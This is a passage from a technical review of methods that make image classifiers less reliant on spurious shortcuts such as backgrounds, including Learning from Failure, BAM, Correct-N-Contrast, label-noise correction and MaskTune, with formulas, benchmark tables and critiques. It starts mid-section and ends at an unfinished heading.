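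The second network, $f_D$, is the one the developer keeps. It trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each example has the weight

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \text{CE}(f_D(x), y)}$$

Suppose the biased network gives a waterbird on land only a 5% chance of being a waterbird, and the second network gives it 50%. The weight is $3.00 / (3.00 + 0.69) = 0.81$. For a waterbird on water, with probabilities of 99% and 70%, the weight is 0.03.

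These weights change at every step, but the exceptions stay upweighted. The biased network never trains with the weights, so it keeps failing on the exceptions. When the second network learns one of them, its own loss on that example falls and the weight rises towards 1. In Just Train Twice, an exception could drop out of the error set when the set was updated, and the method did much worse when Liu and colleagues updated it often.

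The table gives Nam and colleagues' results on test data where the shortcut doesn't predict the label. Corrupted CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in which each type of object usually appears with one type of image corruption.

| Dataset | Training images that follow the shortcut | ERM | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
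| Coloured digits | 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 45.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 17.9% | 31.7% | 29.3% |

The extra bias is essential. On the 99% version of the coloured digits, the second network scored 74.0% when the first was trained with the generalised loss, but 49.9%, no better than ERM, when the first was trained with ordinary cross-entropy. The network trained with cross-entropy had learned enough about digits to classify about half the exceptions correctly, so its loss did not reliably identify them.

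The method performs less well on Waterbirds. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports a worst-group accuracy of 71.0% for it, compared with 68.7% for ERM and 84.6% for Just Train Twice.

Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, make the first model more biased in a different way. Their method, BAM, gives every training example its own adjustable vector $b_i$, with one number per class, and adds it to the network's output during the first round:

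$$R_1(\theta, B) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i) + \lambda b_i,\; y_i\big)$$

Here $B$ is the collection of these vectors, which all start at zero, and $\lambda$ sets their strength. With plain gradient descent, each update moves $\lambda b_i$ by an amount proportional to $\lambda^2$ times the remaining error on example $i$. The network soon fits an image that follows the shortcut, so that image's vector barely changes. The error on an image that breaks the shortcut stays large for longer, and its vector grows until it accounts for the label. The loss on that image is then small, so training does little to make the network itself learn it.

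After this round, BAM removes the vectors and collects the examples that the network then misclassifies. It upweights them as Just Train Twice does, but continues training the same network instead of starting a fresh one. On Waterbirds, continuing gave higher worst-group accuracy than restarting at every first-round length Li and colleagues tried. They also reran Just Train Twice for comparison.

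| Dataset | Just Train Twice, worst group | BAM, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | 78.7% | 83.5% |
| MultiNLI | 68.1% | 71.2% |
| CivilComments | 77.7% | 79.3% |

Their result for Just Train Twice on CivilComments is more than eight points higher than the one originally reported, so the two methods are best compared using only the numbers in this table.

BAM's main advantage is that its results depend less on when the first round stops. With $\lambda = 0$, which removes the vectors, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 82.2% after 80 first-round epochs to 68.9% after 120. With $\lambda = 70$, accuracy was 88.8% after 80 epochs and 88.5% after 120.

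The generalised loss and the per-example vectors both come from research on mislabelled data, where they keep a network from fitting examples whose labels are probably wrong. Learning from Failure and BAM instead use them to find hard examples and give those examples more weight, which is risky if some of the labels are wrong.

### Pairing examples that differ in the shortcut

Upweighting makes an exception count for more, but a network can still represent waterbirds on land very differently from waterbirds on water. In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) train the second model to give such images similar representations. An image's representation is the list of numbers that the network's last hidden layer produces for it.

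The first model is an ERM network with enough regularisation to keep it reliant on the shortcut. Its predictions stand in for the missing attribute, since a network that relies on the background will mostly predict "waterbird" when it sees water. For each training image, called the anchor, the method then samples two sets of images:

- positives, which have the same label as the anchor but a different first-model prediction
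- negatives, which have a different label but the same first-model prediction

If the anchor is a waterbird on water, the positives are mostly waterbirds on land and the negatives are mostly landbirds on water. With $z$ as the anchor's representation, scaled to length 1, the contrastive loss for a positive $z^+$ is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(z^\top z^+ / \tau)}{\sum_{m} \exp(z^\top z_m^+ / \tau) + \sum_{n} \exp(z^\top z_n^- / \tau)}$$

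where the sums run over all the anchor's positives and negatives, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes close representations from distant ones. Lowering the loss moves the anchor towards its positives and away from its negatives. The second model minimises a weighted sum of this loss and ordinary cross-entropy.

Zhang and colleagues support the approach with a bound for each label $y$. It limits how far the loss on the label's worst group can exceed the label's average loss:

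$$L_{\text{wg}}(y) - L_{\text{avg}}(y) \;\le\; B C_1 L_{\text{align}}(y) + \max_{g} C_2 \sqrt{\frac{8 \log(|G_y|/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

$L_{\text{align}}$ is the average distance between the representations of examples with the same label but from different groups, for the two groups that are furthest apart. $B$ limits the size of the final layer's weights, $C_1$ limits how quickly the loss can change, and $C_2$ is the largest possible loss. $|G_y|$ is the number of groups with that label, and the bound holds with probability $1 - \delta$. The waterbird label has two groups, and the smaller has 56 images, so at $\delta = 0.05$ the last term alone is 0.73 times the largest possible loss. The bound therefore guarantees very little on Waterbirds, even with perfectly aligned representations.

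The experiments are stronger evidence. Correct-N-Contrast reached 88.8% on CelebA's worst group, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice, and its lead averaged 3.6 points across four benchmarks. On average it was 0.9 points behind group DRO, but it was 0.9 points ahead when given the true attribute labels, which suggests that errors in the guessed attributes account for much of the gap. On CivilComments, however, Correct-N-Contrast and Just Train Twice were about equal, at 68.9% and 69.3%.

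If the first model fits every training label, all images with the same label get the same prediction, so there are no positives to sample. Zhang and colleagues also tried clustering the first model's representations instead of using its predictions, which worked better.

Le and colleagues rely entirely on such clusters. In a network trained on CelebA, with 95% training accuracy, they found that the clusters largely followed attributes such as gender, age and beards, although it was trained only to classify hair colour. They keep the weights fixed and learn which ones to remove, using a contrastive loss that breaks up these clusters.

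### Testing a finished network with blurred images

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) looks for exceptions after training has converged, when the network has memorised them one by one. If these memorised predictions are more fragile than those based on the rule shared by the other images, applying the same change to every image should alter them more often. Kumar blurs each training image and flags those whose predicted label changes. The method takes two passes through the network per image and doesn't require group labels or choosing a stopping time or threshold. It does require choosing the strength of the blur, and Kumar set its width to about a tenth of the image.

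For the second round, he divides each class into flagged and unflagged images and samples the four resulting sets equally often. The last three columns of the table give test accuracy.

| Group | Training images | Flagged | ERM | Rebalanced with flags | Rebalanced with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
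| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, which is about four fifths of the gain from using true group labels. The blur flagged 169 of the 240 exceptions, while Just Train Twice's error set contained about 117. But only 37% of the 462 images it flagged were exceptions, compared with about 46% of the images in Just Train Twice's error set.

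Kumar considers the false alarms mostly harmless, but they may explain part of the remaining gap. Based on the flag rates, about 255 of the 385 flagged landbirds were on land. After rebalancing, landbirds on water would therefore make up 9% of the sampled images, compared with 25% with true groups. The background would still predict the label 78% of the time. Landbirds on water gained 3 points from the flags, compared with 12 from true labels.

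These results come from one dataset and one training run, and Kumar did not vary the strength of the blur. The choice of perturbation could also matter a great deal. Blurring removes the details of a bird but keeps the colour and layout of the background, so it leaves this shortcut intact. If the shortcut were a fine texture, the blur might remove it and change the predictions for ordinary examples instead.

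### Dividing the data into environments or latent groups

An alternative to picking out individual exceptions is to divide the whole training set into parts where the shortcut works to different degrees. Researchers call these parts environments. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, train a network for a few epochs, then compute a prototype $\mu_c$ for each class, which is the average representation of its examples scaled to length 1. The prototype margin measures how much closer an example is to its own class than to the other:

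$$s(x, y) = \cos(\phi(x), \mu_y) - \cos(\phi(x), \mu_{1-y})$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the example's representation. The half of the data with the lowest margins becomes one environment and the rest becomes the other. If the network has learned the shortcut, a waterbird on land will be relatively close to the landbird prototype and end up in the low half.

The low half of the split contains nearly all the exceptions, but also many ordinary images. Wang and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 0.74 on the Waterbirds training set, which is the average of the share of exceptions placed in the low half and the share of other images placed in the high half. Since 5% of the images are exceptions, this implies that about 96% of them are in the low half, where they make up just under 10% of the images. A perfect ranking would do only slightly better, because the low half has ten times as many images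 as there are exceptions.

The network then continues training with two penalties added to its average loss. One is the variance of the loss between the two environments. The other is positive if scaling the network's outputs slightly up or down would reduce the loss in at least one environment. A rule based on the background makes more errors in the low half, so both penalties discourage it.

Finally, Wang and colleagues freeze the network at several points in training, refit its last layer on validation data with group labels, and keep the version with the best worst-group accuracy. This reached 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. Most of the Waterbirds gain seems to come from refitting the last layer, since doing so on an ordinary network, without any environments, had already reached 92.9%.

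Their controlled comparison on Waterbirds points the same way.

| First-stage training | Worst group before refitting | Worst group after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Split by margin | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Split by loss | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| Split by margin, no penalties | 73.0% | 90.7% |
| Split by margins from a separate, fixed network | 69.0% | 90.6% |

Splitting by plain loss did at least as well as splitting by margin, and refitting almost erased the differences. In another Waterbirds comparison, splitting by margin beat splitting by loss by 3.6 points, but the prototypes in that comparison used group labels from the training set. The largest published advantage is on CivilComments, where ProME was 6.5 points ahead of the best earlier result it was compared with. Those figures come from different experimental set-ups, though, and Li and colleagues' rerun of Just Train Twice reached 77.7%.

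Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, make the division part of the classifier. Their neural classification tree starts with one node for each label. After each round of training, every node splits into an "easy" child for the examples it classified correctly and a "hard" child for the rest. If example $i$ is at node $\ell_i$, its next node is

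$$\ell_i^{(t+1)} = 2\,\ell_i^{(t)} + d_i^{(t)}$$

where $d_i$ is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. Two bird labels become four nodes after one split, and each node has its own output. At test time the highest output determines the label and also shows whether the image resembles the easy or the hard examples of that label.

On Waterbirds, the hard landbird node received 82.2% of landbirds on water, and the easy one received 92.3% of landbirds on land. The division worked less well on a skin-lesion dataset, where coloured patches appear mainly beside benign lesions. The hard benign node received only 47.3% of the benign lesions without a patch.

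Garg and colleagues use no group labels, even to choose settings. They reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, compared with 63.3% and 40.3% for ERM. On a digit dataset with one rare digit, the tree did not improve on ERM, scoring 93.7% compared with 93.9%.

They also calculate how many of the first round's errors should be exceptions. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples that follow the shortcut and $\epsilon$ the probability that the first model's prediction departs from it. Then

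$$P(\text{exception} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, this is 72%. The 46% in Just Train Twice's error set is well below that, partly because its first model also tended to predict the more common label.

### When each signal is available and what it needs

| Signal | When the developer reads it | Group labels used | A way it can fail |
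|---|---|---|---|
| Error set (Just Train Twice) | Before the first model fits the exceptions | Validation set, for tuning | Training runs too long and the errors disappear |
| Loss of a biased network (Learning from Failure) | At every training step | Validation set, for tuning | The biased network learns the core feature too |
| Errors without the added vectors (BAM) | After the first round, even a long one | Validation set, for tuning, or none with a class-accuracy stopping rule | The vectors are too weak to absorb the exceptions |
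| First-model predictions or clusters (Correct-N-Contrast) | After a regularised first round | Validation set, for tuning | The predictions or clusters don't follow the spurious attribute |
| Changed predictions after blurring | After convergence | None | The blur removes the shortcut itself |
| Prototype margin (ProME) | After a short warm-up | Validation set, for refitting and selection | Exceptions don't have lower margins than other examples |
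| Correct or incorrect at each node (classification tree) | After each round | None | The exceptions are easy to learn |

The BAM stopping rule picks the point in training where accuracy differs least between classes. Its results were 0.1 points lower on Waterbirds and 3.4 points lower on CelebA than those obtained using group labels.

An error set separates the groups better at earlier checkpoints, but Kumar's preliminary tests suggest that blurring separates them better at later ones. A developer who has only a finished network can therefore use blurring or clustering without training another first model.

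### Mislabelled examples look like exceptions

Just Train Twice's error sets for MultiNLI contained wrongly annotated examples, and the same can happen with images. A waterbird on water mislabelled "landbird" will end up in the error set along with the true exceptions. This is a practical problem because some image datasets labelled by people have error rates of up to 40%, according to earlier work cited by Oh and colleagues.

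The previous formula can be adapted to show how quickly the errors fill up with bad labels. Assume there are two labels, the first model always follows the background, and a random fraction $\eta$ of the labels is wrong. An image that follows the shortcut enters the error set only if its label is wrong, and an exception enters only if its label is right. The share of correctly labelled exceptions in the error set is then

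$$\frac{(1-\rho)(1-\eta)}{(1-\rho)(1-\eta) + \rho\eta}$$

When the background matches the bird type in 95% of examples, as in Waterbirds, 5% label noise is enough for half the error set to be mislabelled. True exceptions make up 32% of the set with 10% noise and 17% with 20% noise. At 20% noise, repeating every error 100 times would make about 80% of the labels in the second training set wrong.

Oh and colleagues added random label errors to Waterbirds and CelebA and measured worst-group accuracy.

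| Dataset | Method | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds | Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| Waterbirds | Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds | Entropy-based selection | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | ERM | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA | Learning from Failure | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
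| CelebA | Just Train Twice | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CelebA | Entropy-based selection | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

At 20% noise, Just Train Twice's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 13.5%, far worse than guessing and about what a network that had learned reversed labels would get. Learning from Failure's performance held steady on Waterbirds, where it had barely improved on ERM to begin with, but dropped sharply on CelebA.

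Oh and colleagues' own method, entropy-based selection, upweights the examples on which the first model is most uncertain, measured by the entropy $H(x) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. The formula doesn't use the recorded label, so a wrong label affects the selection only if the first model has learned from it. To limit such learning, they train the first model with the loss $2 - 2p_y$, which is twice the generalised cross-entropy at $q = 1$. They also penalise overconfidence and average the predictions from several points in training. With 30% label noise on Waterbirds, exceptions made up as much as 30% of the selected images, six times their share of the training set.

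A noise-resistant loss is not enough if the method still selects the first model's errors. The better that model resists a wrong label, the more likely the example is to count as an error and enter the second round. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* and propose correcting the labels before looking for errors.

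They tested two methods that keep a trained network's representations and refit only its last layer. RAD first trains a heavily penalised last layer, then upweights the examples that layer misclassifies. SELF refits on a class-balanced selection of the misclassified examples with the highest losses. This makes SELF especially vulnerable to label noise, because mislabelled examples tend to have the highest losses.

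Their correction replaces each label with the majority label among the example's $k$ nearest neighbours in the network's representation space. For labels 0 and 1, this is

$$\hat{y}_i = \mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \tilde{y}_j \ge \frac{1}{2}\right]$$

where $\tilde{y}_j$ is the recorded label of neighbour $j$ and $N_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours. If all 15 neighbours truly belong to the same class and each has an independent 30% chance of a wrong label, the vote is wrong only 5% of the time. More neighbours make the vote more reliable, as long as they still come from the right class. On a coloured-digit dataset, where each class forms several separate clusters, Stromberg and colleagues had to use fewer neighbours.

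The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Method | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| RAD with corrected labels | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| SELF with corrected labels | 92.7% | 89.6% | 88.2% | 82.4% |

On CelebA at 20% noise, plain RAD fell to 0%, while the corrected version reached 82.3%. Correction helped SELF less, raising it from 60.0% to 75.8%.

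These tests were easier than many real cases. The representations came from networks trained on clean labels, and Stromberg and colleagues used a clean validation set with group labels for tuning, including the choice of $k$. They cite evidence that networks usually learn fairly good representations even from noisy labels, so training the networks on clean labels may not be essential.

Majority voting could also relabel a true exception if most of its neighbours share its background instead of its class. This seldom did harm in their tests, as the correction lowered results on Waterbirds without noise by at most 0.3 points. But they refitted the last layer on validation images, where each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. In the original training set, the 56 waterbirds on land would have far fewer neighbours of their own kind to outvote the landbirds.

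## Masking the input regions a model relies on

Giving exceptions more weight works only if the training set contains some. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) instead hides the part of each training image that the first model relied on most, then continues training on the masked images. It needs no group labels and works on a finished network, even one that has fitted every training example.

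### From attribution map to masked image

MaskTune has four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM until training is complete.
2. Compute an attribution map for each training image. This is a heatmap that estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the prediction.
3. Set the pixels with the highest values to zero.
4. Continue training the same network on the masked images, with their original labels, for one epoch at a low learning rate.

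The maps come from a technique called xGradCAM, which uses the activations in one of the network's convolutional layers. Each feature $k$ in that layer has a grid of activations $F_k$, and the map is, in outline, a weighted sum of these grids:

$$A(u) = \sum_k w_k F_k(u)$$

where $u$ is a position in the grid and $w_k$ measures how strongly the score of the predicted class responds to feature $k$. MaskTune uses the class that the network ranks highest, even if the recorded label is different, because the aim is to find out what the network relied on. The grid is usually much coarser than the image. In a standard ResNet-50 the last grid is 7 by 7, so each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, and the method enlarges the result to the size of the image.

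If $A_i$ is the map for image $x_i$, the masked image is

$$\hat{x}_i = \mathbb{1}[A_i \le \tau_i] \odot x_i, \qquad \tau_i = \mu_i + 2\sigma_i$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the values in that image's map. The indicator is 1 for pixels at or below the threshold and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies it with the image pixel by pixel.

Masking a few pixels barely affects the network, while a large mask can also destroy useful content. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tried thresholds at the mean and at one, two and three standard deviations above it. The two lowest removed a large part of the image and the highest removed very little, so they chose two standard deviations. At most a fraction $1/(1+k^2)$ of any set of values can lie more than $k$ standard deviations above the mean, so with $k = 2$ the mask covers at most a fifth of the image. A mask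 of this size can cover a small object, but a shortcut that fills the background will stay mostly visible.

The second round lasts one epoch and uses a small learning rate, typically the final, smallest one from the ERM training. Larger learning rates or more epochs made the network lose useful features it had learned in the first round.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

The first experiment used handwritten digits in two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. In the training set, 99% of the low digits and 1% of the high digits had a small blue square in the top left corner. One test set had no squares. The other, called the biased test set, had squares on all the high digits and none on the low ones, so a model that relied only on the square would get every image wrong.

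MaskTune scored 98.3% on the biased test set and 98.5% on the one without squares. As a control, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues masked a randomly placed window in each image, up to half the image's width. This version scored 59.1% and 91.0%, so fine-tuning on partly masked images was not enough by itself. But the control is easy to beat because the random masks almost never hid the square. A 14-by-14-pixel window fits into a 28-by-28 image in 225 positions, and only one covers the corner pixel.

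Another experiment used two coloured patches, either of which was enough to predict the label. The table gives accuracy on the biased test set after repeated rounds of masking and fine-tuning.

| Rounds | New masks added to the old ones | New masks applied to the original images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7% | 28.1% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 30.7% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 24.9% |

After one round, the network could presumably still rely on the other patch. Hiding both patches at once solved the problem, but starting each round from the original images brought a hidden patch back. A developer usually doesn't know how many shortcuts a dataset contains, so Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest adding masks until the network can no longer fit the training data. They used a single round in their other experiments to save time.

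A corner mark is a realistic shortcut in medical images. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) traced a chest X-ray classifier's reliance on text annotations in the corners to one attention head, a component that combines information from different parts of an image. The head relied on the annotations in 123 images, or 61.5% of those tested. After five more epochs of training on the last two layers, it still did so in 122 of them, and after fine-tuning the whole network, in 121. The annotations predicted disease in the training data, so the ordinary loss did not discourage their use. Masking the corners would force the network to predict disease without them.

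### CelebA, corrected Waterbirds and the Backgrounds Challenge

On CelebA, MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 47.2% to 78.0%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. It used no group labels, even for choosing settings. The next best method without group labels, DivDis, scored 55.0% by training several classifiers to disagree with one another. Just Train Twice scored 81.1% with group-labelled validation images but 40.6% without them.

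This gain might look smaller against a stronger ERM baseline. The tuned ERM network in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* reached 79.7% on the same group. Class imbalance may also matter. *Decompose-and-Compose* (Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) reproduced MaskTune's result with a score of 79.4%, but it used class-balanced data, which can raise accuracy on blond men even without masking.

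Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues first corrected the Waterbirds dataset. Some background photographs already contained birds, so an image labelled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. They removed such images by hand. They also relabelled some landbirds that had been marked as waterbirds because of similar species names.

| Method, on corrected Waterbirds | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
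| ERM | 80.8% | 94.0% |
| MaskTune | 86.4% | 93.0% |
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 94.4% |

MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy by 5.6 points, about two thirds of the gap between ERM and group DRO. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues say the corrections had a much larger effect, raising ERM from 60% to 80.8%. But the 60% comes from Sagawa and colleagues' network, which had different training settings. On the original images, ERM reached 72.6% in Liu and colleagues' tests and 70.8% in Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues' tests, so the corrections may account for only 8 to 10 of the 21 points. Group DRO, which scored 91.4% on the original data in Liu and colleagues' tests, did not visibly benefit from the corrections.

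The change of dataset can also mislead readers who compare methods. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues list MaskTune at 86.4% beside an ERM score of 70.8%, an apparent gain of almost 16 points. Their MaskTune entry matches the result on corrected Waterbirds, including the error margins, so the comparison probably mixes the two versions of the dataset.

The Backgrounds Challenge is a harder test for masking because the shortcut can fill most of the image. The last column of the table shows the background gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand.

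| Method | Original images | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Object without background | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 96.3% | 89.8% | 75.6% | 85.6% | 14.2 |
| MaskTune | 95.6% | 91.1% | 78.6% | 88.1% | 12.5 |
| Input morphing (CIM) | 97.7% | 89.8% | 81.1% | not reported | 8.7 |
| Training with generated counterfactual images | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | not reported | 3.3 |

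MaskTune did best on Mixed-Same images and scored higher than the ordinary network when the background was missing, but it scored 0.7 points lower on original images. Input morphing, which learns to transform an image so that irrelevant content matters less, did better on Mixed-Rand. Judging by this benchmark, MaskTune reduced reliance on backgrounds only slightly, possibly because its masks can't cover more than about a fifth of an image.

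### Whether the mask hides the spurious feature

A high value in an attribution map means that the network relied on a region, but the region could contain either a shortcut or a core feature. In a photo of a waterbird on water, for example, masking the bird leaves only water with the label "waterbird", and training on that image reinforces the shortcut.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues offer a short proof in support of their approach. It assumes that training always finds the least complex model with zero training loss, and that both the original model $m_{\text{initial}}$ and the fine-tuned model $m_{\text{final}}$ fit the training data perfectly. If $C$ measures complexity, then

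$$C(m_{\text{final}}) \ge C(m_{\text{initial}})$$

because otherwise the first round would have chosen the fine-tuned model. The same inequality holds for every other model that fits the data, including one that relies on a second shortcut or has memorised the exceptions. It even holds if fine-tuning changes nothing. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect that the second model uses core features.

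The main argument for MaskTune is that masking makes a network use a wider range of features, so that it still works when some are missing. This applies even if the masked feature isn't spurious. If a network recognises cows by their heads, masking the heads makes it learn the texture of the skin, and it can then use both. On ImageNet, with no planted shortcut, MaskTune lowered overall accuracy only from 78.9% to 78.2%, while accuracy rose from 25% to 80% on "projectile, missile" and from 44% to 82% on "crane". Since the overall average fell, other classes must have lost more in total than these gained. Part of the gain on "projectile, missile" may have come from lower accuracy on ImageNet's separate, nearly identical class "missile".

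A network that uses more features is less fragile when one is missing, but it can still make mistakes when two features conflict. For example, a network that uses both the bird and the background can still misclassify a waterbird on land.

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues averaged xGradCAM values over different parts of the training images to check which regions ERM networks rely on. On Waterbirds, the bird scored higher than the background, especially in images with a low loss. Each image in Dominoes combines a photograph, which determines the label, with a handwritten digit that usually agrees with the label. In these images, the digit scored higher than the photograph. They conclude that an ERM network relies more on whichever part makes the label easier to predict across the whole dataset, and that in most realistic datasets this is the core part. If so, MaskTune will often hide the core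 part instead of the spurious one.

The accuracy results don't follow this pattern neatly. On Dominoes, where the network did favour the spurious part, MaskTune scored 65.8% on the worst group, compared with 72.8% for ERM. On MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs in different surroundings, it scored 66.3% compared with 61.3%, even though the network seems to have relied more on the animals. The MetaShift difference is within the margin of error. On Dominoes, the digit takes up half the image, so a mask limited to a fifth of the image may have left enough of the digit to recognise.

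*Attention IoU* (2025) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which 50% to 100% of the birds appeared on the matching background. As the correlation between bird and background grew, attribution moved from the bird to the background, and worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%. The same masking rule could therefore do harm at one level of correlation and help at another.

Decompose-and-Compose takes images with a low loss and hides the pixels with the lowest attribution scores in steps of 20% until the loss rises sharply, which separates the region the network relies on from the rest. Rather than assuming which part is spurious, it tries treating each part as the core feature and keeps the choice that gives the higher worst-group accuracy on validation data. It then combines the core part of one image with the other part of an image from a different class, and refits the last layer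 on these combinations. Worst-group accuracy reached 92.3% on Waterbirds, 89.2% on Dominoes and 78.3% on MetaShift. These results depend on group labels in the validation set, because the attribution map doesn't show whether the region the network relies on is core or spurious.

### Where attribution maps mislead

Even a developer who knows which shortcut to look for may not find it in the map. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues expect MaskTune to fail when the shortcut is a faint change to every pixel, such as the slight colour shift that a particular camera or medical scanner adds. No region stands out, and hiding a fifth of the image leaves the signal in the rest. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) cites earlier work that also concluded that these maps can reveal a shortcut only if it is confined to part of the image.

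Some shortcuts are also invisible to people. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, point out that networks can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or brain scan even when a person can't see which features reveal it. Inspecting maps one at a time is of little use in such cases, so they propose measuring correlations across many maps. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, finds that standard explanation software still handles complex shortcuts poorly. It also finds that many methods rely on an expert to judge the highlighted regions, a step that MaskTune doesn't have.

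*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) compared four attribution methods on networks that had learned to associate a tag on an X-ray with a child's stage of development. It concluded that such methods may fail to reveal a spurious correlation that the user doesn't already know about. The choice of image matters too. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to rely on a red patch in its training photographs of sheep and cows, then misclassified a sheep in a test photograph without the patch. An attribution map of the test photograph could not show the cause, because the patch wasn't there. MaskTune avoids this problem by computing its maps on the training images.

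A further difficulty arises inside the network, where information from one part of an image spreads to other positions. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran a network on pairs of images that were identical except that one lacked a chosen cue, such as the background. At each layer $l$, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the image without the cue, then measured how far the prediction moved:

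$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x^{-})}$$

Here $z(x)$ is the original score of the predicted class, $z(x^-)$ is its score for the image without the cue, and $z_l$ is its score after the replacement. A value near 1 means that the replacement at the cue's location in layer $l$ removes the cue's effect, and a value near 0 means that the effect remains. In 86% to 93% of the pairs, the value dropped and stayed low from some layer onwards, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network.

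Attribution methods such as xGradCAM usually use activations from a late layer, where a high value at one position may reflect information from elsewhere in the image. Masking that position could then leave the source of that information unmasked.

Wang and Lu also tested removing the cue from the input of an ERM network when the developer knows the cue's location. Averaged over two types of network, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 75.8% to 85.7%, but accuracy on images that follow the shortcut fell from 98.1% to 93.0%. Replacing the cue's activations at a suitable layer inside the network instead gave 93.8% and 97.2%, respectively. Their method learns how to make this replacement from matched pairs of images and also needs a mask of the cue for every test image.

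### Abstaining when the two models disagree

A developer can use both of the networks that MaskTune produces. If the first relies mainly on the background and the second mainly on the bird, a disagreement between them suggests an unusual combination of bird and background. In selective classification, a system may leave such cases unclassified and pass them to a person.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues analyse this for linear regression with more features than training examples. Let $s$ be the feature that MaskTune hides and $z$ the vector of remaining features. Because there are so many features, some linear rule $s = \beta^\top z$ holds exactly in the training data. They take the rule with the smallest weights, and assume that both models are also the smallest-weight solutions that fit the labels. If the first model gives $s$ the weight $\hat{w}$, the two predictions on a new example differ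 by

$$f_{\text{final}}(z) - f_{\text{initial}}(z, s) = \hat{w}\,(\beta^\top z - s)$$

The models therefore agree exactly when the relationship between the hidden feature and the others is the same as in training. If cows always stood on grass in the training data, a cow on a beach breaks this relationship, so the predictions differ.

Neural networks almost never agree exactly, so the practical version multiplies the probabilities that the two networks give to each class. It answers with class $c$ only if

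$$p_{\text{initial}}(c) \cdot p_{\text{final}}(c) > \gamma$$

and it picks $\gamma$ on validation data so that the system answers a chosen share of cases. Suppose the first network gives a waterbird on land a 10% chance of being a waterbird, and the second gives it 80%. The products are 0.08 for "waterbird" and 0.18 for "landbird", so a threshold of 0.5 leads to no answer. For a waterbird on water with probabilities of 95% and 90%, the product is 0.86 and the system answers.

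The MaskTune paper tested the approach on small photographs, house numbers, and pictures of cats and dogs. When methods could skip 5% or 10% of cases, MaskTune's error rate was within half a percentage point of that of one-sided prediction, a strong earlier method, and was lower in three of the six comparisons. MaskTune had the lowest error on all three datasets when it had to answer every case, but this involved no abstention, and combining two networks often reduces errors by itself. None of the datasets had a planted shortcut, so the experiments don't show whether disagreement between the networks reliably identifies the images where a shortcut fails.

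### Refilling the masked region from other images

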